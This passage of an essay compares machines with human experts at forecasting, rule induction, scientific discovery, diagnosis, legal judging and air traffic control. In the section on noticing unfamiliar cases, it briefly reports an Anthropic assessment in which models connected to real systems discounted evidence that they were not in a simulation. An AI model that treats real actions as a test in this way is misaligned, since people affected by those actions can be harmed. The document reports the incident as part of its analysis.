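Human forecasters write the center's official forecasts after looking at the output of many models, so these forecasts allow a comparison with people. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports Franklin's figures for the season up to 6 September. In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's model predicted storms' tracks better than the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days. It had also beaten the official forecast at nearly every range in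 the 2025 Atlantic season, as Lowry wrote in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In 2026, the two were about equally accurate on storm strength.

The forecasters had more help than the committee's "humans", since they could consult other models and had worked with DeepMind's since 2025. That makes their defeat more convincing. But they were not aiming only at accuracy. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a forecast that doesn't swing back and forth every six hours, so the forecasters change theirs gradually, and the center accepts some loss of accuracy for this. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall but jumped around erratically, and Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Lowry's figures therefore show that the machine is better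 at predicting where a storm will go, but not that its raw output is the better public forecast.

Nobody has learned a new principle of meteorology from this success. The model works with squares of the atmosphere 28 kilometres wide, but meteorologists had believed that accurate forecasts of a storm's strength required much finer detail. According to Google DeepMind, how the model does so well at this resolution is an open research question.

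### Finding a rule from three examples

The best-known tests of finding a rule from a few examples are the puzzle sets ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet published in 2019, and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, from 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply that change to a new grid. Here is a very easy puzzle in the same style, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells.

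```
Example 1          Example 2          Example 3          Test

R . .    R R R     . . .    . B .     . . .    . . .     B . .    ? ? ?
. . . →  . . .     . B . →  . B .     . R . →  R R R     . . . →  ? ? ?
. . .    . . .     . . .    . B .     . . .    . . .     . . .    ? ? ?
```

After two examples, the direction of the line might depend on the cell's colour or its position, with corner cells filling a row and central cells filling a column. In the third example, a red cell in the centre fills a row, so the direction must depend on colour. The answer to the test is a blue left-hand column.

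Three examples can be enough because each one contains a lot of information. A grid of nine cells with three possible states can be filled in 3⁹, or 19,683, ways. If a million wrong rules produced outputs at random, only about 50 would match the first example, and probably none would match the second as well. Real candidate rules often produce the same outputs, which is why the puzzle needed a third example to separate colour from position. A language model can eliminate wrong rules explicitly by writing many short programs, running each on the examples and keeping those that reproduce every output.

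Some rule always fits the examples but gives a different answer to the test. One such rule is that red fills a row and blue fills a column, except in corners, where blue does nothing. People reject this rule because it is needlessly complicated. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a solver must prefer some rules to others, and it will do well if its preferences resemble those of the puzzles' designers.

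Machines were very bad at inductive reasoning until recently. GPT-4o solved about 5% of ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) describes a harder set of puzzles, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 3% at the time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on that set in November 2026, according to an ARC Prize result quoted by Mowshowitz. The average human participant scored roughly 60%, although every puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore did much better than the average participant but slightly worse than the participants combined.

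One objection is that developers have had years to train models on puzzles in this format. Such training can teach a model which kinds of rule the designers like without improving its ability to find other kinds. The objection has some force because people come to the test with little or no practice, but it is less convincing now that the same model has also done well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

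### Choosing what to test

The designer of a grid puzzle chooses the examples, but scientists have to choose their own, which people are surprisingly poor at. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted. Only six students announced the correct rule without first announcing a wrong one.

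The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many students suspected something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two, and tested it with sets like 8, 10, 12. That set fits both rules, so a "yes" couldn't show which one was right. In a good experiment, the answer depends on which rule is correct. A student who tried 1, 2, 3 expecting a "no" would have learned at once that the narrower rule was wrong.

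Wason's puzzle is in so many textbooks that language models have probably been trained on the answer, so researchers need new tests. ARC-AGI-3 is one such test, because every action in it is an experiment. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* describes an evidence-gathering game in which the best models beat only some of the human players. Together, these results suggest that the strongest agents are at least as good as a typical person at choosing experiments, provided each experiment is quick and has a clear result.

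### Orbits without Newton

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of gravitation. The force F between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them, while G is a constant:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned this law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems (an R² of 1 would mean no error).

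The researchers then trained the network further, to predict the force on a planet at each moment. If it had learned Newton's law in order to predict orbits, a few examples of forces should have been enough. But its force predictions for our solar system were poor, even after training on 1% of the true values.

To see what law the network was following, the researchers trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran this search on five samples and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave the masses, speeds and positions directly to a comparison model, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

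In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It never learned this well enough to measure distances accurately. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

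These changes alone produced a network that resembled Kepler. With the last 100 positions to work from, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve. To get something closer to Newton, the researchers let the network use only the last two positions. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network can predict the next position well only if it computes the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues could read the force from inside this network almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the network that used 100 positions.

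This shows that a general-purpose network can learn something equivalent to Newtonian force, but people supplied much of the insight. They decided that the network should use only the two latest positions, and they knew to look for a force inside it, since it did not write out a law. Liu's team had also simplified the problem to planets orbiting one sun of fixed mass. Training for accuracy alone would not have led to the Newtonian network, because the network that resembled Kepler made better long-range predictions.

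In the late 1970s, Pat Langley developed BACON, a much simpler program that wrote out one of Kepler's laws. It searches tables of numbers for quantities that stay constant. Given each planet's distance from the sun, D, and the length of its year, P, it detects that both increase together and tries D/P. This falls as D rises, so it tries the product of the two, D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies D²/P by D/P and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. BACON succeeded because it searched only simple formulas and a person had already chosen the two relevant columns. The committee's claim that no machine could reason inductively was therefore out of date within about thirty years, at least for finding a formula in a well-chosen table.

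### Models from before the discovery

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a test that happens to use the committee's example. Researchers would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a Nature report, describes several attempts at similar tests.

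Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. According to AI Productivity, it had 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens, then from some 2,600 physics texts by scientists such as Newton and Maxwell. Hla gave it observations that had puzzled physicists around 1900, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905. But it mostly failed, producing plausible period language with no sign of understanding how the observations were related.

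Even the occasional good answer is hard to interpret. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes extra training that rewarded the model for reasoning about observations that contradicted the physics of its time. Whoever chooses those observations and rewards the answers knows the physics that came later, and may pass some of that knowledge to the model.

In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, that they built from text published before 1931. They call such models free of contamination by construction. That is true only if every document is dated correctly, and 张 reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. The team also found that models trained on this old text could write some correct new programs in Python, a language from 1991, after being shown a few samples.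 This is a striking case of learning rules from a few examples, though writing a short program is much easier than discovering relativity.

The failures are weak evidence about the best current systems, because Hla's model was trained on about 1/700 as much text as the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention. Nobody can solve this by building a bigger model, because far less text survives from before 1911 than a leading model needs. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a more general procedure, in which experts choose a past breakthrough and prepare a dataset of everything known before it. They concede that preparing the dataset would be hard.

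Another approach is to use a modern model and disguise the discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles that omit the terms of their field. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why the disguise matters. It tested a model with 20 billion parameters on three real episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. In each, the model had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. It chose correctly 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% of the time when it did not, about what guessing would give. It always got special relativity right, even without the names, because the formula is recognisable whatever its symbols are called. One small model and five episodes are not much evidence, but the result is a reason to be wary of crediting a model with a discovery it may have read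 about.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tests models in worlds with invented physical laws, which they cannot have read beforehand. It scores induction separately from the later steps of formulating a law, predicting from it and reviewing it.

### Conjectures that held up

Mathematics has the best documented cases of machines proposing something new and true, because a proof can settle the matter. In 2021 Gal Raayoni, Ido Kaminer and colleagues described the Ramanujan Machine, a set of programs that search for formulas for constants such as π and e. One of the formulas was

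e / (e − 2) = 4 − 1 / (5 − 2 / (6 − 3 / (7 − …)))

The left side is about 3.78442. Stopping the right side after one, two and three fractions gives 3.8, 3.7857 and 3.7845. The programs found that the two sides matched to many digits and proposed that they are equal if the fractions continue forever. This step is inductive, since no finite number of matching digits proves that the sides are equal. Mathematicians later proved this formula and several others.

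The Ramanujan Machine did not learn, however, and its designers had decided in advance what kind of formula it would look for. In the same year, Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind used a learned system to study knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by its geometry and by algebraic quantities such as the signature. A network could predict the signature from the geometry much better than chance, though few had expected the two kinds of description to be closely related. The team worked out which measurements the network relied on, combined them into a new quantity and conjectured a formula relating it to the signature. They then found counterexamples to the formula, revised it and proved the new version.

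In that case the machine found evidence of a relationship, and people turned it into a principle. The mathematician Yang-Hui He remarks in *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics* that the growing use of AI in these subjects might seem counter-intuitive because they demand rigorous proof. That demand also helps, because it lets mathematicians use a machine's guesses without trusting them.

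Since then AI systems have settled famous conjectures, but proving or refuting someone else's conjecture is mainly deduction. A new physical principle also needs evidence from the world. A New York Times article published in Russian as *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (2026) reports that AI has revolutionised parts of mathematics, but that the situation in physics is different.

### Whether discovery is only recombination

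In May 2026, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, considers this a conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions and did not simply try every possibility. But 张 reports that he also said the system combined ideas already in the mathematical literature and did not make an unexpected leap as Einstein did.

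In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) follows the philosopher Charles Peirce in separating induction from abduction, which is the invention of a hypothesis to explain an observation. Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, because he had very little data that Newton's theory failed to explain, or by deduction, because the theory's axioms were new. Zahavy concludes that language models could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but are "structurally incapable" of inventing them.

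If this history is right, Einstein was a poor example for the committee to choose, because its definition of induction required masses of data and he had almost none. A machine could then be excellent at induction as the committee defined it and still be unable to do what Einstein did.

Zahavy's conclusion about machines is less convincing. An agent that infers a diverted flight from the entry "DIV" has already invented a hypothesis to explain an observation. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) raises the harder problem of whether some discoveries require a change in the set of possible explanations. In the learning formula, the correct rule would be missing from the N candidates. This is a barrier for BACON, because no amount of data would lead it to curved space. A language model can write any sentence or equation, so the right theory is always among its possible outputs. The model still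 has to find that theory and recognise its value, and nobody has shown that this is impossible.

The usual reply to the charge that models recombine existing ideas is that people do too. *GIANTS* (2026) describes human scientific breakthroughs as a synthesis of a few earlier works, and tests whether a model can reconstruct a paper's main insight from the papers it built on. Einstein fits the description fairly well. People had known since Galileo's time that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate, and the geometry of curved space came from Bernhard Riemann, whose work Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann pointed out to him.

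The reply refutes the claim that recombination cannot be discovery. It does not show that machines and people contribute equally, because it leaves out who chose the ingredients. In the GIANTS task, the researchers pick the earlier papers. The designers of the Ramanujan Machine fixed the form of its answers, and Erdős had posed the question that the AI system settled. Einstein had help with the mathematics, but he noticed for himself the need to explain why all bodies fall at the same rate, and he decided which ideas might explain it.

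### Verdicts on prediction, rules and principles

Machines have overtaken people at predicting new cases when records are plentiful and the future resembles the past. The hurricane results are strong evidence because the forecasters were experts who had the help of other models, yet they predicted storm tracks less accurately than the machine two seasons in a row. People still have a role in deciding how to present a forecast to those who must act on it.

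Machines have also overtaken the average person at finding a rule from a few examples, at least in puzzles and games with exact rules. As recently as May 2025, the best model could solve almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It is less clear how machines compare with people when observations are noisy or experiments are slow and expensive, as they usually are in a laboratory.

The committee's claim still holds for forming a new scientific principle. Scientists have formed many since 1951, while the machine discoveries described here depended on people to choose the question, the material or the form of the answer. This verdict rests on the historical record rather than a matched test of people and machines, which very few individual scientists would pass either. The models that failed to rediscover modern physics were small, so a stronger system trained on carefully dated text might do better.

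## Exercising judgment

Suppose the crew of a cargo aircraft report smoke in the cockpit and then stop answering. A storm covers the nearest long runway, and the next one lies beyond a city. The controller has to estimate where the aircraft will go, decide how much to disrupt other flights to clear a path for it, and realise early that the silence is not a simple radio failure, though it looks like one. Afterwards, the controller will have to explain each instruction to an inquiry.

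The committee called all of this judgment and attributed most of it to memory for similar cases. But judgment includes at least four things: predicting what will happen, weighing the possible outcomes, recognizing when a case is outside one's experience, and taking responsibility for the decision. A store of past cases helps greatly with prediction but hardly at all with taking responsibility for the result.

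### Formulas against experts

Three years after the 1951 report, the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would do well in college. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and makes a prediction. In the statistical method, a clerk puts the facts into a formula fitted to past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the experts.

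In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the experts in nearly half the studies and about as well in most of the others, while the experts did better in only eight. The pattern was the same for more experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

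Formulas have an advantage because they always give the same answer to the same facts. Suppose an expert's method, applied consistently, would give ratings that correlate 0.5 with what later happens. If 36% of the variation in the actual ratings is random, because the expert is tired or has just seen a very different case, the correlation falls to 0.5 × √0.64, or 0.4. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg fitted a separate formula to the judgments of 29 clinicians who diagnosed psychiatric patients from test scores, one for each clinician. The formula was usually slightly more accurate than the clinician it modeled.

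Meehl also described the main weakness of formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would abandon the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs. Meehl accepted such exceptions but warned that experts see them too often, so their overrides make predictions less accurate overall.

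Daniel Kahneman had studied experts' mistakes, and Gary Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and nurses. In 2009, they published an agreement on when to trust an expert's intuition. The situation must have regularities that the expert can perceive, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not.

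Controllers have the regularities and feedback that reliable intuition requires when they predict whether two aircraft will pass too close to each other, which they do many times a day. But they have had no practice with an emergency unlike any they have seen, so the committee's example of judgment is the kind of case in which expert intuition deserves the least trust. Machines also need both conditions, but they can use regularities too weak for a person to notice.

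### Forecasting world events

Each of Meehl's formulas predicted one kind of outcome, but a language model can now forecast elections, wars and prices. The human benchmark is superforecasters, people who finished near the top of large forecasting tournaments. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

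ForecastBench, the main public forecasting comparison, takes some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and generates others from databases on subjects such as economic figures and armed conflicts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that a model cannot have trained on the answers because the outcomes are unknown when it makes its forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model it had tested, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. Models had already passed the general public, whose median forecast fell from second place to 22nd in a year. The Institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

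Its more recent *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that this has probably happened. If the entry from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still get a result at least this favourable by chance about 41% of the time. The Institute interprets the results as parity rather than a machine lead. Failing to find a difference does not prove equality, but it undermines the claim that people are ahead.

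Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. According to its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the two sides answered entirely different questions, and the benchmark adjusts for difficulty to compare them. On another version of the leaderboard, superforecasters ranked first overall and led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, on a scale from 0 to 100 where an uninformed guess scores 50. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its complaint about the old baseline is sound, and the Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

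On the benchmark's market questions, *The copier line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster could have matched the price by copying it. The price combines the judgments of many bettors, so neither the best machines nor the superforecasters have shown they can improve on the crowd.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gave a similar outside estimate. It extended earlier trends to July 2026 and put the best human forecasters narrowly ahead, with AI about six months from matching them. A few leading superforecasters said they were no longer confident they could beat AI.

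### Diagnosing a patient step by step

Medical diagnosis is closer to the controller's emergency, because the doctor has to decide what to find out before deciding what is wrong. Most tests of medical AI skip that step by giving the model a complete summary. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (carried by KSL as *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

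In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A physician or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request, such as one for a named blood test rather than "blood work".

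The published cases do not include results for every test that a player might order. At first the Gatekeeper answered that the missing results were unavailable, but players could infer from this which lines of inquiry were wrong. The researchers therefore had it invent results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

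Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one picks tests that would distinguish between them, and one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks for errors. They then agree on the next step.

The 2025 results greatly exaggerated MAI-DxO's lead over physicians. The system's diagnostic accuracy reached up to 85.5%, while physicians with a median of 12 years' experience averaged 20%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the 21 physicians, all generalists, could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Most doctors would turn to at least one of these when faced with a baffling case.

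Microsoft published a fairer comparison in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the results.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

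On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Textbooks and online references raised the physicians' score on the hard cases by 14 points, which fits the committee's view that judgment depends heavily on finding the right stored case. Even with these references, the physicians scored less than half as well as the machine. The emergency cases matter because a system could do well on the journal's cases by always suspecting a rare condition, which would be much less useful in an ordinary emergency department.

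The comparison is still limited to individual physicians. A hospital would send many of the journal's patients to specialists, but no specialist teams took part. The test also handicapped the physicians by making them work through typed questions without seeing or touching a patient, a format that suits a language model very well.

A language model also graded the diagnoses. In the 2025 version, it counted a diagnosis as correct if treatment would stay largely the same. Nori and colleagues had physicians regrade 56 diagnoses by the system and 56 by people. They disagreed with the grading model on only five of the 112, and in four of those the model had been too strict, so biased grading cannot explain a gap of this size.

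Other studies have found similar results on accuracy. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026), which summarizes an earlier *Science* paper, reports that OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on several kinds of problem, including real emergency cases. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out that the emergency task was to give a second opinion, not to manage a patient in real time.

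A model can also reason poorly and still reach the correct final answer. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 models on 29 standard cases. Every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did badly at listing the diseases that might explain the symptoms. Doctors rely on that list early on, when they know little and a disease they overlook may be the dangerous one.

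### When a probability is high enough to act on

A diagnosis or forecast does not by itself determine what to do. Suppose a storm will reach an airport with probability p, and a controller has to decide whether to hold departures. Holding flights for a storm that never comes is a false alarm, with loss C_FA. Letting them leave into a storm is a miss, with loss C_miss. For simplicity, correct decisions have zero loss.

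If the controller holds the flights, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA, because the hold is a mistake only if the storm stays away. If the controller lets them go, it is p × C_miss. Holding is better when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_FA to both sides gives C_FA < p × (C_FA + C_miss), and therefore

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the controller should hold the flights whenever the probability exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

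| Chance of a storm | Expected cost of holding | Expected cost of not holding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.80 |

This is the same choice of cut-off that arises in signal detection theory, now with the costs written out.

A better forecast does not determine how bad a missed storm is compared with a needless delay. Suppose one person would hold flights when the chance of a storm is above 10%, while another thinks a needless delay is just as bad as a miss and so would hold them only above 50%. At a 20% chance, the first would hold the flights and the second would not. If a better model raises the figure to 30%, they still disagree. They agree only if the forecast drops below 10% or rises above 50%. A perfect forecaster would give only 0% or 100%, so how they weigh the two errors would make no difference to the choice. Better prediction therefore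 leaves fewer cases in which the choice depends on values, but in an emergency some usually remain.

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues reported on a program they had trained on New York City bail cases to predict which defendants would commit a crime if released, measured chiefly by whether they failed to return to court. They estimated that judges who followed the program's ranking could have cut crime by about 25% while jailing as many people as before, or jailed about 42% fewer people with no more crime. The program predicts better than the judges in both cases, but its predictions don't determine which of the two outcomes a city should want.

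The same choice is built into MAI-DxO. In the 2025 study, one setting reached 79.9% accuracy at an estimated $2,397 per patient, and another reached 85.5% at $7,184. Moving from the first setting to the second costs about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a missed diagnosis would harm the patient and what else the money could buy.

A machine can, in a sense, learn how to weigh one kind of error against another from people's past decisions. If controllers have always held flights once the chance of a storm passed 10%, their behaviour implies that they treat a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. But the machine learns whatever past decision-makers cared about, along with their prejudices and mistakes. If they disagreed among themselves, someone still has to choose whose weighting to use.

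### Language models as judges

Courts provide a good test of weighing because judges must decide how much weight to give the written law relative to everything else in a case. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. GPT-4o and the judges decided an appeal in an invented war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

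The judges were swayed by sympathy for the defendant and hardly at all by precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, and so had law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

In a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 decided which state's law should govern a dispute over a car accident. The model chose the legally correct law every time. Only about half of the 61 federal judges who had taken the original test chose it.

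If judging means applying the law as written, GPT-4o was clearly better than the judges in both experiments. Many lawyers think a judge should also soften a rule when it would produce an unjust result, and by that standard it could be a fault that the defendant did not influence GPT-4o's decisions. Even so, the judges' decisions are hard to defend. Sympathy might explain them in the war crimes case, but it had no measurable effect in the accident case, so it cannot explain why so many judges departed from the law there.

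Both disputes were invented, and each model answered from documents alone. The disputes still show that the winner can depend on how good judgment is defined, even when everyone agrees on what the people and the machine did.

### Noticing that a case is unfamiliar

The broken leg in Meehl's example is easy to recognise because everyone knows that someone with a broken leg is unlikely to go out for the evening. But experts sometimes have to notice that something is wrong before they know what it is. Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew were spraying a kitchen fire in a small house. The water had little effect, the living room was too hot, and the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire had been in a basement the crew did not know about.

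People tend to remember stories like this, but nobody collects the times a commander felt uneasy about an ordinary fire. People can also miss very odd things. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into a set of lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for signs of cancer. The gorilla was 48 times the size of a typical nodule, but 20 of the radiologists did not report seeing it.

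Many learned systems have difficulty with unfamiliar cases. A network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and cars has to divide all its probability among those three, even if the picture shows a helicopter. Engineers can add a warning by training several networks on the same pictures. The networks usually agree about a familiar picture, so if one gives "car" 15% and another gives it 97%, the picture is probably unlike anything they trained on.

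Such warnings do not always work. In a 2019 paper, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained networks to estimate how probable a picture was, which should have given unfamiliar pictures low ratings. Networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than new photographs of animals and vehicles.

Language models can express doubt in words instead of having to choose from a fixed list of answers. Zhangyue Yin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by mixing ordinary questions with ones that have no known answer. On a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, GPT-4 scored 75.5% and people 84.9%. The human figure comes from only two volunteers, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

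A system may have the evidence and still fail to act on it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined tests in which its models had been told they were in a simulation but were connected to real systems. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. They needed to question what they had been told, much as the fire lieutenant questioned the report of a kitchen fire. A person whose employer had announced a drill might also explain away such evidence, so the incidents do not show how much better people would have done.

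### AI agents in simulated air traffic control

Most air traffic control is routine, and machines do the routine work well in simulation. In 2019, Marc Brittain and Peng Wei trained a system by trial and error to control aircraft speeds in busy simulated traffic and prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close if nobody intervened. It resolved 99.97% of conflicts at intersections and 100% at merging points.

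In a 2024 experiment, Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun of Delft University of Technology used language model agents to resolve conflicts between aircraft. The agents read the traffic situation from a simulator and issued instructions to the aircraft. The best arrangement resolved all but one of 120 conflicts, some of which involved four aircraft. Some agents had an "experience library", which stored lessons from earlier conflicts and retrieved them when a similar one arose. Drawing on past cases in this way is very close to what the committee meant by judgment.

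Project Bluebird is more ambitious. NATS, the company that controls most of Britain's upper airspace, runs it with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. They hope eventually to test an AI system on a section of real airspace. For now, their agents work in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of British airspace that includes the uncertainty in how aircraft respond to instructions.

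Mallard, one of the project's agents, is mostly hand-designed rather than learned. Its designers gave it a library of strategies that expert controllers use to keep aircraft apart. Mallard combines these into a plan and simulates the plan many times, with different winds, slow pilots or lost radio contact, before it issues an instruction. In the first report on it, in 2026, Mallard resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and British controllers found its behaviour similar to their own reasoning.

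Trainee controllers need more than success on simplified traffic to qualify, so in 2026 Ben Carvell and colleagues on the project proposed testing AI agents on the same simulator exercises that trainees take. The exercises would follow a curriculum approved by the regulator, with human instructors as examiners. This test provides a much better human baseline than a count of conflicts, because the instructors can also mark down an instruction that is safe but clumsy or confusing to a pilot.

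None of the conflict results tests the committee's example. The aircraft were flying normally, and the loss of radio contact in Mallard is an emergency that its designers foresaw. To test judgment as the committee meant it, examiners would have to remove one kind of emergency from an agent's training and library, then present it without warning to the agent and to controllers who had never handled it either.

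People may do worse on that test than the committee's example implies. Fitts and colleagues wrote that people vary greatly under extreme stress, and that some break down completely. Controllers now also learn general procedures for emergencies. The steps in ASSIST, a European checklist, are to acknowledge the problem, separate the aircraft from others, keep the radio frequency quiet, inform those who need to know, support the crew and give them time. An agent could follow most of that list. The committee tied the need for human judgment to how much of the work written procedures did not cover, and that share has shrunk since 1951.

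Examiners would also find an unprecedented emergency hard to mark. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of an airliner leaving New York. The controller quickly offered runways at two airports, but the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. In later simulations, pilots who turned back at once reached a runway in about half their attempts. When investigators added 35 seconds for the crew to work out what had happened, the attempt failed. An examiner who knew only the first result might have marked the captain's decision as a mistake.

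### Who answers for the decision

The committee wanted a general solution to "the problem of dividing responsibility between men and machines" (a phrase de Winter and Dodou also quote). By "responsibility" it mostly meant work. An automatic railway signal can be responsible for preventing collisions in that sense, but if it fails and trains collide, investigators question the railway.

Being answerable for a decision means that others can demand an explanation from whoever made or authorised it, blame or punish them, or claim compensation from them. Societies assign this responsibility by role. Aviation law, for example, makes the captain the final authority on an aircraft, even if a passenger is a better pilot.

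A collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows that whoever is responsible for a decision may not be the one best able to make it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were flying towards each other at the same height. The automatic warning system on the airliner told its crew to climb, and the one on the cargo jet told its crew to descend. The only controller on duty, who was watching two screens while some equipment was down for maintenance, told the airliner to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

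The automatic warning systems had given better instructions than the controller. Regulators concluded that pilots should follow the automatic warning when it conflicts with a controller's instructions, because the machine performs this task better. Legal responsibility for the accident still fell on people, and a Swiss court later convicted four employees of the air traffic control company.

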